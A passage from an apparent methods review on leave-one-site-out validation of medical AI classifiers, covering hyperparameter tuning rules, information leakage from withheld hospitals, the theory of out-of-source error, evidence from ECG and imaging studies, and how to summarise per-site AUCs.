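| held-back images from the test domain | labelled test-domain images are available | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Tuning on random held-back images seems to beat tuning on a withheld training domain by 3.2 percentage points, but most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of handwritten digits in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. Without Colored MNIST, the gap is 0.8 points. On these digits, tuning on a withheld domain gave an accuracy of 34.2%, against 52.0% for the random split. This is the opposite of what one might expect, because tuning on random held-back images rewards any shortcut that works in the training domains, and colour is such a shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not conclude from their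 results that the random split is the right rule.

Tuning on the test domain gave the best average, and on one collection, wildlife photographs from different camera locations, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%. It did this with a limit of 20 settings and without using the test domain to decide when to stop training. The images used for tuning were separate from those used for the final score, so the gain came from settings that suited the test domain and not just from luck with particular images. Tuning this way requires diagnosed cases from the test hospital, so the score is too high as an estimate for a new hospital that has none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the rule as a reference point and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also treats it as leakage and uses the random split instead, but leaves open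 whether a better rule exists.

More recent work has not found a clear advantage for tuning on a withheld domain either. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, combined the two legitimate approaches in one rule. From 64 settings, the rule keeps the 16 that do best on random held-back images. It then picks the setting with the best average performance across withheld training domains, after subtracting a penalty for variation between them. Zaveri developed the rule on two image collections, then tested it unchanged on two others with 14 test domains in total.

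Accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 0.097 percentage points higher with the rule than with the random split alone. The 95% interval, from −0.685 to +0.960, allows a modest benefit or a modest harm. The rule did better in five test domains and worse in nine. In all 14, the setting it chose had scored better across the withheld training domains than the setting chosen using the random split, as intended, but this improvement did not carry over reliably to new domains.

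Zaveri suggests several reasons. With four domains, one of them withheld for testing, each inner model trains on two domains while the final model trains on three, and the best setting for two may not be the best for three. Scores from a handful of domains are also noisy, and a new domain may differ from the known ones in ways that they don't differ from each other. The mismatch in the number of training domains would be severe in a study of three hospitals, where each inner model would train on data from only one.

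All this evidence comes from non-medical data, so we can infer little from it about the size of any difference in medical images. It still gives developers with few hospitals a reason to start with the random split, which takes less computation, as long as they keep each patient's images together. Whichever rule they use, they should choose it before the test begins.

### Choosing what to withhold when sites overlap

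Grouping the data by hospital, region or scanner rarely gives the same groups. For example, hospitals A and B might be in the north and C and D in the south, while A and C use scanner model X, B uses Y and D uses Z.

| Withheld | New to the model | Still represented in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | hospital A | scanner X, through C; the north, through B |
| Every hospital with scanner X (A and C) | scanner X and both hospitals | both regions, through B and D |
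| Every northern hospital (A and B) | the north, both hospitals and scanner Y | scanner X, through C |
| Hospital D | hospital D and scanner Z | the south, through C |

Withholding hospital A does not test the classifier on an unfamiliar scanner, for the same reason that withholding one of the two 40× hospitals in the stomach-tissue study does not. Withholding hospital D introduces new patients and a new scanner at the same time, so if performance falls, we cannot tell which was responsible. No split of these four hospitals would separate the two, because only hospital D uses scanner Z.

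*Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (Rahman and Bagci, 2026) has a simpler layout. Rahman and Bagci trained a network to sort X-rays of single teeth into healthy, decayed, crowned and root-filled, using 5,300 images from two Bangladeshi clinics with no patients in common. They trained on each clinic's images in turn and tested on the other's, and performance barely fell on average. They note that both clinics used the same X-ray unit and sensor, so the test covers a change of population but not of device.

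What to withhold depends on the classifier's intended use. A company that plans to sell a classifier to hospitals with scanner models already in its training data can withhold hospitals. If it expects customers with other scanners, it also needs to withhold all scans from a given scanner model, at every hospital that uses it. Where a hospital owns two models, some patients may have been scanned on both, and developers must then remove those patients' other scans from the training data. Baygin and colleagues accept that a study may need more than one such analysis, but advise against averaging results that answer different questions.

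### Grouping many hospitals into folds

Withholding hospitals one at a time takes a long time when there are many, so researchers can instead group whole hospitals into a few folds and withhold one fold at a time. Helland, Ferles and colleagues did this in *Segmentation of glioblastomas in early post-operative multi-modal MRI with deep neural networks* (2023), using data from 956 patients at twelve hospitals. Their networks outline any brain tumour that remains after surgery. They set aside the 73 patients from Amsterdam as a test set and divided the other eleven hospitals into five folds of 151 to 237 patients. Trondheim and Gothenburg, the two largest, each formed their own fold, while four small hospitals shared one.

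Researchers in one study grouped eleven hospitals into five folds, citing training time. They compared two networks with five combinations of scans each, which takes 50 training runs with five folds and would take 110 if each hospital were withheld separately. With grouping, each model trains on fewer hospitals, and a fold's score combines the results of all the hospitals in it. Researchers can still calculate a separate result for each hospital from the saved predictions, provided that each has enough patients of each class.

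For one of the two networks, Helland and colleagues stopped training when performance on the validation data no longer improved, and they also used the validation results to choose the threshold for marking tumour. The validation data were the withheld fold, so the fold scores partly reflect this tuning. Amsterdam is the cleaner test, though it is only one hospital.

### How information leaks from the withheld site

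The simplest leak comes from running a step on all the sites before withholding any. Baygin and colleagues give a teaching example in which the labels are random, so no classifier can do better than chance. If the researcher selects the most promising features using all 60 cases and then cross-validates, accuracy is 93.3%. If the features are selected afresh within each training set, it falls to 51.7%. Withholding whole hospitals does not prevent this if the researcher has already used their diagnoses to select features.

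Harmonisation, which tries to remove differences between sites from the data, is particularly risky. ComBat, a widely used method, estimates how much each site shifts and stretches each measurement, then reverses those effects. Because it treats every difference between sites as unwanted, it also removes much of the disease signal if one site has most of the patients and another has most of the healthy people. Researchers often prevent this by including the diagnoses in ComBat's input, so that it preserves differences related to disease. But ComBat then needs the diagnosis of everyone in the test set, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

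Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured the effect when using brain scans from two sites to tell people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment from healthy controls. In the uneven version, one site supplied 100 patients and 10 controls, and the other supplied 10 patients and 100 controls. In the even version, each site supplied equal numbers of patients and controls.

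| Harmonisation | AUC, uneven sites | AUC, even sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.813 | 0.709 |
| Fitted on all scans before splitting, using diagnoses | 0.839 | 0.712 |
| Fitted on training scans, but using test diagnoses to adjust the test scans | 0.838 | 0.710 |
| Fitted on training scans, without diagnoses | 0.638 | 0.710 |

With uneven sites, harmonisation appeared to help only when it had access to the test diagnoses, and without them it removed much of the signal. With even sites, it made almost no difference. The 0.813 without harmonisation is probably inflated, since a model can use the site to predict the diagnosis when the sites are so uneven. To avoid using the test diagnoses, Nieto and colleagues propose harmonising each test scan once under each possible diagnosis and training a second model to combine the resulting predictions. This gave an AUC of 0.843 with uneven sites.

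Both sites seem to have supplied training and test scans in these experiments, so the results do not show how large the leak would be in a leave-one-site-out test. ComBat is also harder to apply in such a test, because it has no correction for a hospital that was absent when it was fitted, and researchers can estimate one only from the withheld hospital's own images.

Public datasets can overlap, which lets test images leak into the training data. For example, an X-ray competition reused films from the NIH collection. Researchers who treated the two as separate sites could withhold one and still train on the same films from the other. Comparing file names will not catch this, and exact file comparison misses resized or compressed copies, so researchers need to compare the images themselves and trace where each collection came from.

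Pretraining raises a similar problem, because a large medical collection used to pretrain a network may include the withheld hospital's images, and perhaps its diagnoses. Helland and colleagues started one of their networks from the weights of an earlier model for outlining tumours before surgery. Their patients belonged to a broader dataset whose pre-operative scans had already featured in earlier work, so a reader would need to know which hospitals' scans were used to train the earlier model to judge how new each hospital was. Pretraining on everyday photographs does not carry this risk. Developers who start from a medical network should obtain a list of the hospitals that supplied its training data. If there is no list, they cannot claim that the withheld hospital was entirely new.

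The hardest leak to prevent comes from rerunning the test after seeing its results. Suppose a team sees a poor score at hospital C, changes the preprocessing and runs the whole test again. The model still hasn't been trained on any diagnoses from C, but C's score has influenced its design. After several such rounds, the team has tuned on every hospital in the dataset. The five-hospital stomach-tissue study, *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, reports that changing one training setting raised the AUC by 0.016, but the researchers did not adopt the change because that would have meant tuning on the withheld hospitals.

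Choices made before the test can have the same effect. Rahman and Bagci used only the training clinic's patients to decide when to stop training, but they had chosen the network design by comparing five candidates on data from both clinics. The effect is probably small here, since four of the five scored almost equally well. It would be larger with many candidates whose scores differed more.

Dropping a hospital after seeing its score is also a form of tuning. Collins and colleagues mention that developers may investigate a hospital where the model does badly, and that this could lead them to exclude that hospital and develop a new model. There can be good reasons to do so, such as faulty labels. But an average over the remaining hospitals would leave out the low score that prompted the exclusion, so the developers should report the original scores as well.

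### Labels and unlabelled images from the new site

Using the diagnoses of test patients for training, tuning or threshold setting invalidates the test. Using unlabelled images from the withheld site is legitimate, because a real hospital could supply them before it starts to use a classifier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish domain generalisation, in which developers have no data from the new site, from unsupervised domain adaptation, in which they have its images but no labels. The two support different claims, so researchers need to state which one they tested.

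| What developers use from the withheld hospital | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | performance from the first patient onwards |
| Unlabelled images | performance after the hospital has supplied a batch of images |
| The proportion of its patients who have the disease | performance after adjustment to local prevalence |
| Diagnosed cases from patients outside the test | performance after local tuning |
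| Diagnoses of the test patients | nothing that a new hospital could expect |

The stomach-tissue study states that its alignment step uses unlabelled slides from the withheld hospital, and reports that the AUC is only 0.002 lower without them. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the result depends on those slides. A stricter test would take the unlabelled images from patients outside the test set, because a hospital setting up a classifier does not yet have images of its future patients.

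Any adjustment of predicted risks to the new hospital should be reported just as openly. de Jong and colleagues describe setting a model's baseline risk at a withheld site either from the known frequency of the disease there or by choosing the value that best fits the site's data. If the second method uses the test patients' own diagnoses, the average predicted risk will match the observed frequency by construction, and the test cannot show whether it would have matched without the adjustment. The adjustment does not change the AUC.

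Developers with access to unlabelled images also have to choose among adaptation methods without diagnoses to compare them on. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) examines ten adaptation methods and 13 criteria for choosing a model without labels, under changes of institution, patient group and imaging type. Earlier comparisons had mostly used everyday images and had chosen between versions of a single method, so it was unclear how these criteria perform on medical images. Developers can avoid relying on the criteria by treating each training hospital in turn as the new one, hiding its diagnoses during adaptation, and then using those diagnoses to see which method worked best. They can then commit to that method before opening the images from the withheld hospital.

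## How well does the test predict results at a new hospital?

Developers usually treat the average score from a leave-one-site-out test as a forecast of performance at a hospital outside the dataset. In *Multiple-source cross-validation*, Geras and Sutton (2013) worked out what this average estimates and what conditions the sites must meet for the forecast to hold.

### What the average estimates

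In their model, every site has a set of characteristics, written *β*. For a hospital, *β* would cover its case mix, scanners and labelling habits. Each site's *β* is an independent draw from one population of sites, and the site's cases are then draws from a distribution that depends on *β*. The out-of-source error is the expected error on a case from a freshly drawn site:

out-of-source error = E[*L*(*f*_D(*x*), *y*)]

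*D* is the training data, *f*_D is the model the training procedure produces from it, *x* is an image from the new site and *y* is the correct diagnosis. *L* is the loss, for example 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a correct one. E is the average over all the datasets the developers might have collected and all possible new sites. The out-of-source error therefore describes the training procedure across a population of hospitals, and a particular model may do better or worse at a particular hospital.

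Suppose the dataset has five hospitals. For each hospital, the test trains a model on the other four and measures its error at the one held out, then averages the five errors. Because the hospitals are independent draws from one population, the expected error is the same whichever hospital is held out. The average therefore has the same expected value as the error of a model trained on four hospitals and tested on a newly drawn fifth. In general, a test with *K* sites gives an unbiased estimate of the out-of-source error for a model trained on *K* − 1 sites.

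An unbiased estimate would be correct on average if the study were repeated many times with new hospitals, but a single study can still be far off. Geras and Sutton prove that no unbiased estimator of the variance exists. The five errors are correlated because any two of the models share three training hospitals, but this does not change the expected value of their average.

The derivation assumes that every site has the same number of cases, which Afendras and Markatou (2016) call too restrictive in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*. The argument still holds when sizes differ, provided that a hospital's size is treated as one more characteristic drawn along with the rest. It also holds for an AUC computed separately within each withheld hospital, because it requires only one result per hospital.

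### Why the estimate is usually a little pessimistic

The final model is trained on all *K* hospitals, one more than each model in the test was trained on, so its error at a new hospital is usually slightly lower than the test's estimate. Random cross-validation estimates the error on new patients at the same *K* hospitals, which is usually lower still.

A simple case shows how large the two biases can be. Suppose the task is to predict how bright a normal liver will look on a scan, and the model always predicts the average brightness of its training scans. The average brightness varies between hospitals with variance *v*, and each hospital supplies the same large number of scans. The table gives the expected squared error due to differences between hospitals, in multiples of *v*.

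| Hospitals in the dataset | Random cross-validation | Leave-one-site-out | Final model at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Random cross-validation is too optimistic by 2*v*/*K*, and leave-one-site-out testing is too pessimistic by *v*/(*K*(*K* − 1)). With five hospitals, these errors are 0.40*v* and 0.05*v*, respectively. With two hospitals, leave-one-site-out testing is too pessimistic by 0.50*v*. A real classifier will not follow these formulas, and an extra hospital does not always help it.

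Geras and Sutton tested the theory on Amazon product reviews, using ten product categories as the sites and a simple classifier that judged whether each review was positive. They drew a few categories for cross-validation and one more to measure the true out-of-source error, and repeated the draw 200 times. On average, withholding whole categories somewhat overestimated the error, and random folds underestimated it. With more data, the estimate from withholding categories converged on the true error, while the estimate from random folds converged on a different value.

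### A large check on electrocardiograms

The most thorough medical check used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, rather than images. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, combined 103,438 recordings from five sources: three in China, one in the United States, and one covering Germany and other European countries. Some sources pool several hospitals, and one Chinese source covers eleven. The task was to assign each recording up to 17 labels, which covered 16 diagnoses and normal rhythm.

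The study set one of five sources aside as the true test and treated the other four as the developers' dataset. It estimated the AUC on those four in two ways, with four random folds and by withholding each source in turn. It then trained a final model on all four and measured its AUC on the fifth. The error of each estimate is the estimated AUC minus the measured one, so a positive error means the estimate was too optimistic. Each source served once as the true test, which gave five errors per method.

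Leinonen and colleagues did this for four algorithms. Two were deep networks, a residual network and a transformer, that took the electrical signal itself as input. The other two, logistic regression and the decision-tree method XGBoost, used 22 features, including age and sex. The results below are for the macro-averaged AUC, the mean of the separate AUCs for each label. Standard deviations are in brackets, and the overall error is √(mean² + standard deviation²).

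| Algorithm | Mean error, random folds | Mean error, leave-source-out | Overall error, random folds | Overall error, leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.001 (0.045) | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) | 0.076 | 0.026 |

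Random folds overestimated performance on average for all four algorithms. Withholding whole sources removed most of this bias, though it underestimated the transformer's performance by 0.030. Pooling the predictions for all labels before computing the AUC gave a similar pattern. Random folds then overestimated the AUC by 0.062 to 0.180 on average, while the average error from withholding whole sources was between −0.022 and +0.008.

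Overall error fell much less evenly, by about two thirds for XGBoost but hardly at all for the transformer. For the residual network, the leave-source-out estimate was almost right on average, but its errors had a standard deviation of 0.137, so an individual forecast could easily be wrong by 0.1 or more in either direction. Part of this spread is unavoidable because the test estimates an average over hospitals, and even a perfect estimate of that average would be wrong for an unusual hospital.

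Random folds would also have given a developer false confidence, because their AUCs were high, hardly varied between folds, and were nearly the same whichever source Leinonen and colleagues had set aside. The leave-source-out scores varied more, which at least indicated that performance depended on the source.

The evaluation used only five sources. A 95% confidence interval for the residual network's average leave-source-out error would run from about −0.18 to +0.16 if its five errors were independent, but they are not, because the training sets overlap. The claim that the method has almost no bias therefore depends more on the theory, and on the similar results for the four algorithms, than on the network's average error of −0.006. Those similar results are not four separate confirmations, because all four algorithms used the same five sources.

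Some of the optimism of random folds may come from having recordings of the same patient in both the training and test sets. This could have happened with the European source, which has more recordings than patients and no patient identifiers in its public data. It is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the sources differed enough for a network to identify a recording's source 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source.

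Leinonen and colleagues also tried the more common design, in which developers have only one source. They ran random five-fold cross-validation within each source, then tested the model on the other four. Cross-validation overestimated the macro-averaged AUC on average in 19 of the 20 combinations of source and algorithm. For the residual network, the average overestimate ranged from 0.013 to 0.071 depending on the training source.

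### Evidence from images

Similar evidence for images is more limited. Many imaging studies report both random-split and leave-one-site-out results, but finding out which better predicts performance at a new hospital also requires testing the model at a hospital that neither evaluation used.

Reguig, Chupin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning brain MRI quality control*, come fairly close. They trained classifiers to detect brain scans spoiled by artefacts such as blurring, then compared the cross-validated AUC with the AUC on unrelated collections. Two of their training sets had the same number of scans, 2,189, but very different numbers of sites. One came from three scanners at a Paris research institute and the other from 60 sites in a French national network. These are the results without the optional preprocessing:

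| Training scans | Cross-validated AUC | AUC on a 17-site autism collection | AUC on a two-site psychiatric collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 scanners | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 60 sites | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

A developer could not have predicted from the cross-validated scores which model would transfer better. On the autism collection, the score fell by about 0.09 for the model trained on scans from three scanners and by 0.03 for the model trained on scans from 60 sites. Both models' scores fell further on the psychiatric collection. Different experts had rated the outside scans under different rules, which probably explains some of these drops.

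However, this comparison does not directly test leave-one-site-out estimates, because Reguig and colleagues compared withholding whole sites with using random folds only in the inner loop, where they chose the settings. They describe the outer loop, which produced the scores in the table, only as a classical split into training and test data.

*Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) compares several kinds of cross-validation with results on separate validation data in brain imaging. The withheld groups were people or recording sessions, not hospitals, so the results are weak evidence about performance at a new hospital. Withholding single samples gave very optimistic estimates when training and test samples came from the same person, and estimates from every kind of cross-validation varied widely around the validation result.

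Even without data from an outside hospital, researchers can measure how much the choice of split matters. In *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of MRI scans of pancreatic cysts, pooling all the predictions for one type of scan gave an AUC of 0.782 with internal folds and 0.775 with whole centres withheld. Averaging the AUCs of the separate folds or centres instead gave 0.813 and 0.712. The apparent drop in AUC at a new centre was therefore either 0.007 or 0.101, depending on how the researchers combined the results.

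Leave-one-site-out scores can also be higher than those from random cross-validation. In *Artificial intelligence for detection of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer*, Echle, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise a genetic feature of bowel tumours from tissue slides, using nine cohorts totalling 8,343 patients. In seven of the nine, the AUC was higher for a network trained on the other eight cohorts than for random cross-validation within the cohort. In the Düsseldorf cohort, for example, it was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for cross-validation.

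This does not contradict the theory, because the two networks trained on very different amounts of data. Düsseldorf had only 196 patients, while the other eight cohorts together had more than 8,000. Random cross-validation predictably overestimates performance at new hospitals when it uses the same multi-hospital dataset as the leave-one-site-out test. But within one small cohort, the lack of training data can outweigh the advantage of a familiar site.

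### What training on fewer scanners costs

How pessimistic the test is depends on how much a model gains from one more site. Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, studied this for scanner differences alone. They scanned a single phantom, an artificial body part printed in iodine ink on paper from a real patient's CT scan, on 13 scanners at eight Swiss centres. The phantom's liver has six marked regions: two cysts, two areas of normal tissue, a metastasis and a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels). Since the phantom never changed, any differences between the images came from the scanners and their settings.

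A classifier had to name the tissue in small patches of these regions. Amirian and colleagues withheld each scanner in turn and designed the test so that the number of training scanners could vary from 1 to 12. They report the accuracy for the two extremes, using three kinds of image features:

| Features | 1 training scanner | 12 training scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed measurements (radiomics) | 0.920 | 0.986 |
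| Small convolutional network | 0.949 | 0.998 |
| SwinUNETR, a large pretrained network | 0.819 | 0.985 |

With SwinUNETR features, the classifier misclassified about 18% of patches from an unfamiliar scanner after training on one scanner, and 1.5% after training on twelve. The error was 0.2% in random ten-fold cross-validation, where every scanner contributed to both training and testing. Even with twelve training scanners, random folds made the classifier look noticeably more accurate than it was on an unfamiliar scanner, although both accuracies were very high.

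The experiment shows that training on scans from one device can reduce a classifier's performance on others, but the size of the gain from using twelve scanners will not carry over directly to patients. The training and test scans show the same six pieces of printed tissue, so the classifier is never tested on a cyst it has not seen before. Twelve scanners also supply about twelve times as many scans as one, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

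The withheld scanners also resembled scanners in the training data. Two Siemens models each appear twice among the 13 scanners, at different centres. When Amirian and colleagues withheld one of these four machines and trained on the other twelve, the training data still included scans from the other machine of the same model. Every manufacturer had at least two scanners in the study, so the twelve-scanner test never involved a manufacturer missing from the training data. Amirian and colleagues warn that scans from one manufacturer resemble each other and can bias an evaluation.

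*Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022) gives a better idea than those two extremes of how quickly the benefit of extra scanners levels off, though for outlining brain structures, not for diagnosis. It trained networks on 1, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 70 datasets, with 15 scans from each, and tested them on new scans from the training datasets and on scans from four other datasets. The gap between the two results shrank and then disappeared as datasets were added. Here too, the total number of scans grew with the number of datasets.

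If gains level off like this, training on *K* sites instead of *K* − 1 makes little difference when *K* is large but can make a great deal when *K* is two or three. Leinonen and colleagues likewise warn that with data from only two or three hospitals, removing one may take away so much variety that the test seriously underestimates the final model's performance.

### Are the hospitals a random sample?

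The theory requires the new hospital to come from the same population as the hospitals in the dataset. Research consortia recruit hospitals with digital archives, staff who can label images and an interest in research, so the hospitals in their datasets are not a random sample. The Swiss phantom study included all five of the country's university hospitals, but only one cantonal hospital and two private clinics.

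The way researchers assemble a dataset can make its sites more alike than hospitals are in general. The French network that supplied Reguig and colleagues' 60 sites had tried to standardise scanner settings across its studies. Leinonen and colleagues left out a sixth source, from St Petersburg, because its 74 recordings lasted 30 minutes, while those from the other sources lasted seconds or a few minutes. This was sensible for their experiment, but it removed the source that differed most from the others.

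The hospitals in a dataset may also not be independent. If they all follow the same imaging protocol, or one team labels all their images, every training set and test set shares that practice. Models can benefit from this consistency, and withholding one hospital at a time cannot show how they would perform at a hospital with a different practice. The test can therefore overestimate performance at a new hospital, and this error can easily outweigh the slight underestimate that comes from training on one hospital fewer.

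An example from Afendras and Markatou shows how much the prediction error at a new hospital depends on how its average compares with those of the other hospitals. Three sites have ten measurements each, with averages of −*μ*, 0 and *μ* and a within-site variance of 1. The model again predicts the average of its training data. With *μ* = 1, the expected squared error is 1.05 when the middle site is withheld and 3.30 when either outer site is, so the test gives an average of 2.55 across the three sites.

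The final model, trained on all three sites, predicts a value close to 0. At a new site with an average of 0.5, its expected error is about 1.28, half the test's estimate. At a site with an average of 3, the expected error is about 10. The developers could not have foreseen this larger error from the three original results, because the site's average lies outside the range they sampled.

Afendras and Markatou use the example to argue for a different definition of out-of-source error. They object that the error for the withheld middle site stays at 1.05 however far apart the sites are. Their definition treats the set of sites as fixed and gives larger sites more weight, and each model is trained on one site and tested on another. In the example, this gives an error of 3.1. The error measures how well a model trained at one hospital performs at others in a known group. It doesn't require assuming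 that the sites are a random sample, but it can't be used to predict results at hospitals outside the group.

Echle and colleagues' results show the same problem with real patients. Eight of their nine cohorts, from Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, had leave-one-cohort-out AUCs between 0.85 and 0.96. The ninth, from northern Israel, had an AUC of 0.74. Cross-validation within the Israeli cohort gave only 0.70, so the model's unfamiliarity with that cohort is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and something about its slides, tumours or labels may have made the task harder. Without that cohort, the other eight results would have given little indication that an AUC this low was possible.

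A team that wants to use its result for a rural clinic or another country therefore needs a reason to think that the new place resembles the hospitals in its data. Having many patients isn't enough. The ECG study had 103,438 recordings, but over 70% came from China, so they are weak evidence about a clinic in rural Kenya, for example.

Developers can partly test the assumption by withholding all hospitals of one type. In the ECG data, they could withhold all three Chinese sources and train on the 30,240 American and European recordings. A large drop in performance would be a clear warning, although the smaller training set might cause some of it. A small drop would suggest that the classifier can be moved between those regions, but the test would not cover types of hospital that are missing from the data.

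## How should the results from different hospitals be combined?

A leave-one-site-out test with five hospitals produces five lists of scores, each from a different temporary model. Researchers usually want to report one number, but they can calculate it in several ways, and each measures something different.

| Summary | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Site-averaged AUC | the mean of the AUCs within each withheld site | How well does the classifier rank patients at an average hospital? |
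| Patient-weighted AUC | the same mean, weighted by each site's number of patients | How well does it rank patients at the hospital where an average patient in the dataset was treated? |
| Pooled AUC | one AUC from all the predictions in a single list | How well do the scores rank patients from all the hospitals in one common queue? |
| Worst-site AUC | the lowest of the within-site AUCs | How badly did it do at any hospital in the test? |

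Pooling all patients into a single list can give a lower AUC than averaging the AUCs from each site. Consider two sites, each with one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient scores 0.9 and the healthy one 0.6 at site 1, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 at site 2. The classifier ranks the patients at each site perfectly, so both sites have an AUC of 1.0, as do the site average, the patient-weighted average and the worst site. The pooled list contains four pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient. Three are in the right order, but site 2's diseased patient scores below site 1's healthy patient, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

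In general, the pooled AUC is an average over every combination of sites:

pooled AUC = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *Pᵢ* *Nⱼ* *Aᵢⱼ* ÷ (*P* × *N*)

Here *Pᵢ* is the number of diseased patients at site *i*, *Nⱼ* is the number of healthy patients at site *j*, and *P* and *N* are the totals. *Aᵢⱼ* is the fraction of pairs ranked in the right order when the diseased patient comes from site *i* and the healthy one from site *j*. Only the terms with *i* = *j* are within-site AUCs, and with several sites they usually cover a minority of the pairs.

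Pairs of patients from different sites do provide some information. In the example, no single threshold separates diseased from healthy patients at both sites, which would matter to anyone who wanted to use one threshold everywhere. But in a leave-one-site-out test, the two scores in such a pair come from different temporary models, so some of the mismatch comes from the test itself and would not arise with the single final model. Reporting sensitivity and specificity at each withheld site, using the threshold chosen on the training sites, is a more direct check of a common threshold.

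For a claim about new hospitals, the average AUC across sites is usually the better main result, with each site's AUC reported beside it. The lowest AUC is a useful warning, but it often comes from a small site with an unlucky sample. It also tends to fall as more sites are tested, even if the classifier works equally well at all of them.

### Stomach tissue: two summaries, two winners

The five-hospital Korean study, *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, is a good illustration because its researchers tested their comparisons on both the site average and the pooled AUC. The task is to tell malignant stomach tissue from normal. A digitised slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the researchers cut each slide into small patches and used a pretrained network to turn each patch into a list of numbers, or features.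 An "aggregator" then combines the patches into one score for the slide. Attention pooling, a standard aggregator, takes a weighted average of the patch features using learned weights. The researchers' own model, CHIME-MIL, adds stages that combine patches into regions and link neighbouring regions.

| Withheld hospital | Slides | Malignant | AUC, attention pooling | AUC, new model | Difference |
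|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,636 | 31% | 0.791 | 0.793 | +0.002 |
| B | 1,183 | 29% | 0.855 | 0.870 | +0.015 |
| C | 334 | 37% | 0.797 | 0.835 | +0.038 |
| D | 685 | 49% | 0.820 | 0.840 | +0.020 |
| E | 198 | 29% | 0.873 | 0.878 | +0.005 |

The new model's figures in this table come from one reference run, in which the AUC averaged 0.843 across hospitals. Weighting each hospital by its number of slides lowers that average to 0.824, because hospital A supplied 52% of the 5,036 slides and had the lowest AUC. The researchers' main result is the mean of three other training runs, with an average AUC of 0.837 across hospitals and a pooled AUC of 0.814.

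The headline model beat attention pooling by 0.010 on the site average (*P* = 0.014 after correction for multiple comparisons) but was 0.002 worse on the pooled AUC (*P* = 0.44). The researchers point out that hospital A dominates the pooled AUC, and that the pooled AUC also depends on how comparable the scores are across hospitals. The second factor probably matters more for the change of sign. The headline model did at least slightly better at every hospital in the reference run, so any weighted average of those results would favour it, whatever hospital A's weight. But about 66% of the pairs in the pooled AUC involve two different hospitals, and the model can lose its lead on those pairs.

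The researchers chose the pooled AUC as their main measure in advance, and added the site average because it appears in their tables. The planned analysis found no advantage for the new model, but a reader who saw only the site average would have thought the new model was better.

Neither figure compares the two aggregators fairly, because the new model also aligned features between hospitals, used a tuning set balanced by hospital, and averaged two models with different patch sizes. When both aggregators used one patch size and no alignment, the new model was 0.007 worse on both measures. With alignment for both, it was 0.008 worse on the site average but 0.005 better on the pooled AUC, so the two measures disagreed again, this time in the opposite direction. A much simpler method, which keeps only the largest value of each feature across the patches, reached a site average of 0.855 with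 the same alignment and two patch sizes, and was significantly better than the new model on both measures.

### What the alignment does

To align the hospitals, the researchers compute the average feature vector over all of a hospital's patches and subtract it from each of those patches' feature vectors. This removes any constant offset that the hospital's stain or scanner adds to the features, and it needs no diagnoses. The alignment reduced a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying a slide's hospital from 91% to 71%, compared with 52% for always guessing hospital A.

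In the standard version, the withheld hospital's average comes from its own unlabelled slides. Ten slides were enough, since using all of the hospital's slides changed the mean AUC by less than 0.001. The stricter variant uses nothing from the withheld hospital and subtracts the average of the four training hospitals' vectors instead. This variant lowered the AUC by only 0.002.

The alignment raised attention pooling's site average by 0.009 but lowered its pooled AUC by 0.008, so whether it helps also depends on the summary. One possible reason is that a hospital's average vector reflects its patients as well as its scanner. Almost half of hospital D's slides are malignant, a higher share than at the other hospitals, so subtracting its average vector may make all of its slides look healthier. That would hardly change the ranking within D but would lower its malignant slides in the pooled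 ranking.

### What the *P* values cover

The researchers calculated their *P* values with a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. They drew 10,000 resamples, using the same slides for both models each time. For the site average, they resampled slides within each hospital and kept the five hospitals fixed. The *P* value of 0.014 therefore accounts for variation among slides within these hospitals, but not for how the result might differ with other hospitals.

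A rough alternative is to treat the five hospitals in the table as a sample from a larger group of hospitals. The mean of their differences is 0.016, and a 95% confidence interval based on the spread between them runs from about −0.002 to +0.034. The interval includes zero, but with only five hospitals it depends heavily on its assumptions.

### Pancreatic cysts: comparing like with like

*Cyst-X* covers 764 patients at seven centres in the United States, Turkey and the Netherlands. Its researchers trained a network to pick out patients with high-risk pancreatic cysts, meaning cysts with cancer or severely abnormal cells, from patients with low-risk cysts, harmless cysts of other kinds or a normal pancreas. They did this separately for two types of MRI scan, T1-weighted and T2-weighted, and summarised the results in several ways:

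| Summary | T1, random folds | T1, centre withheld | T2, random folds | T2, centre withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over folds | 0.787 | – | 0.813 | – |
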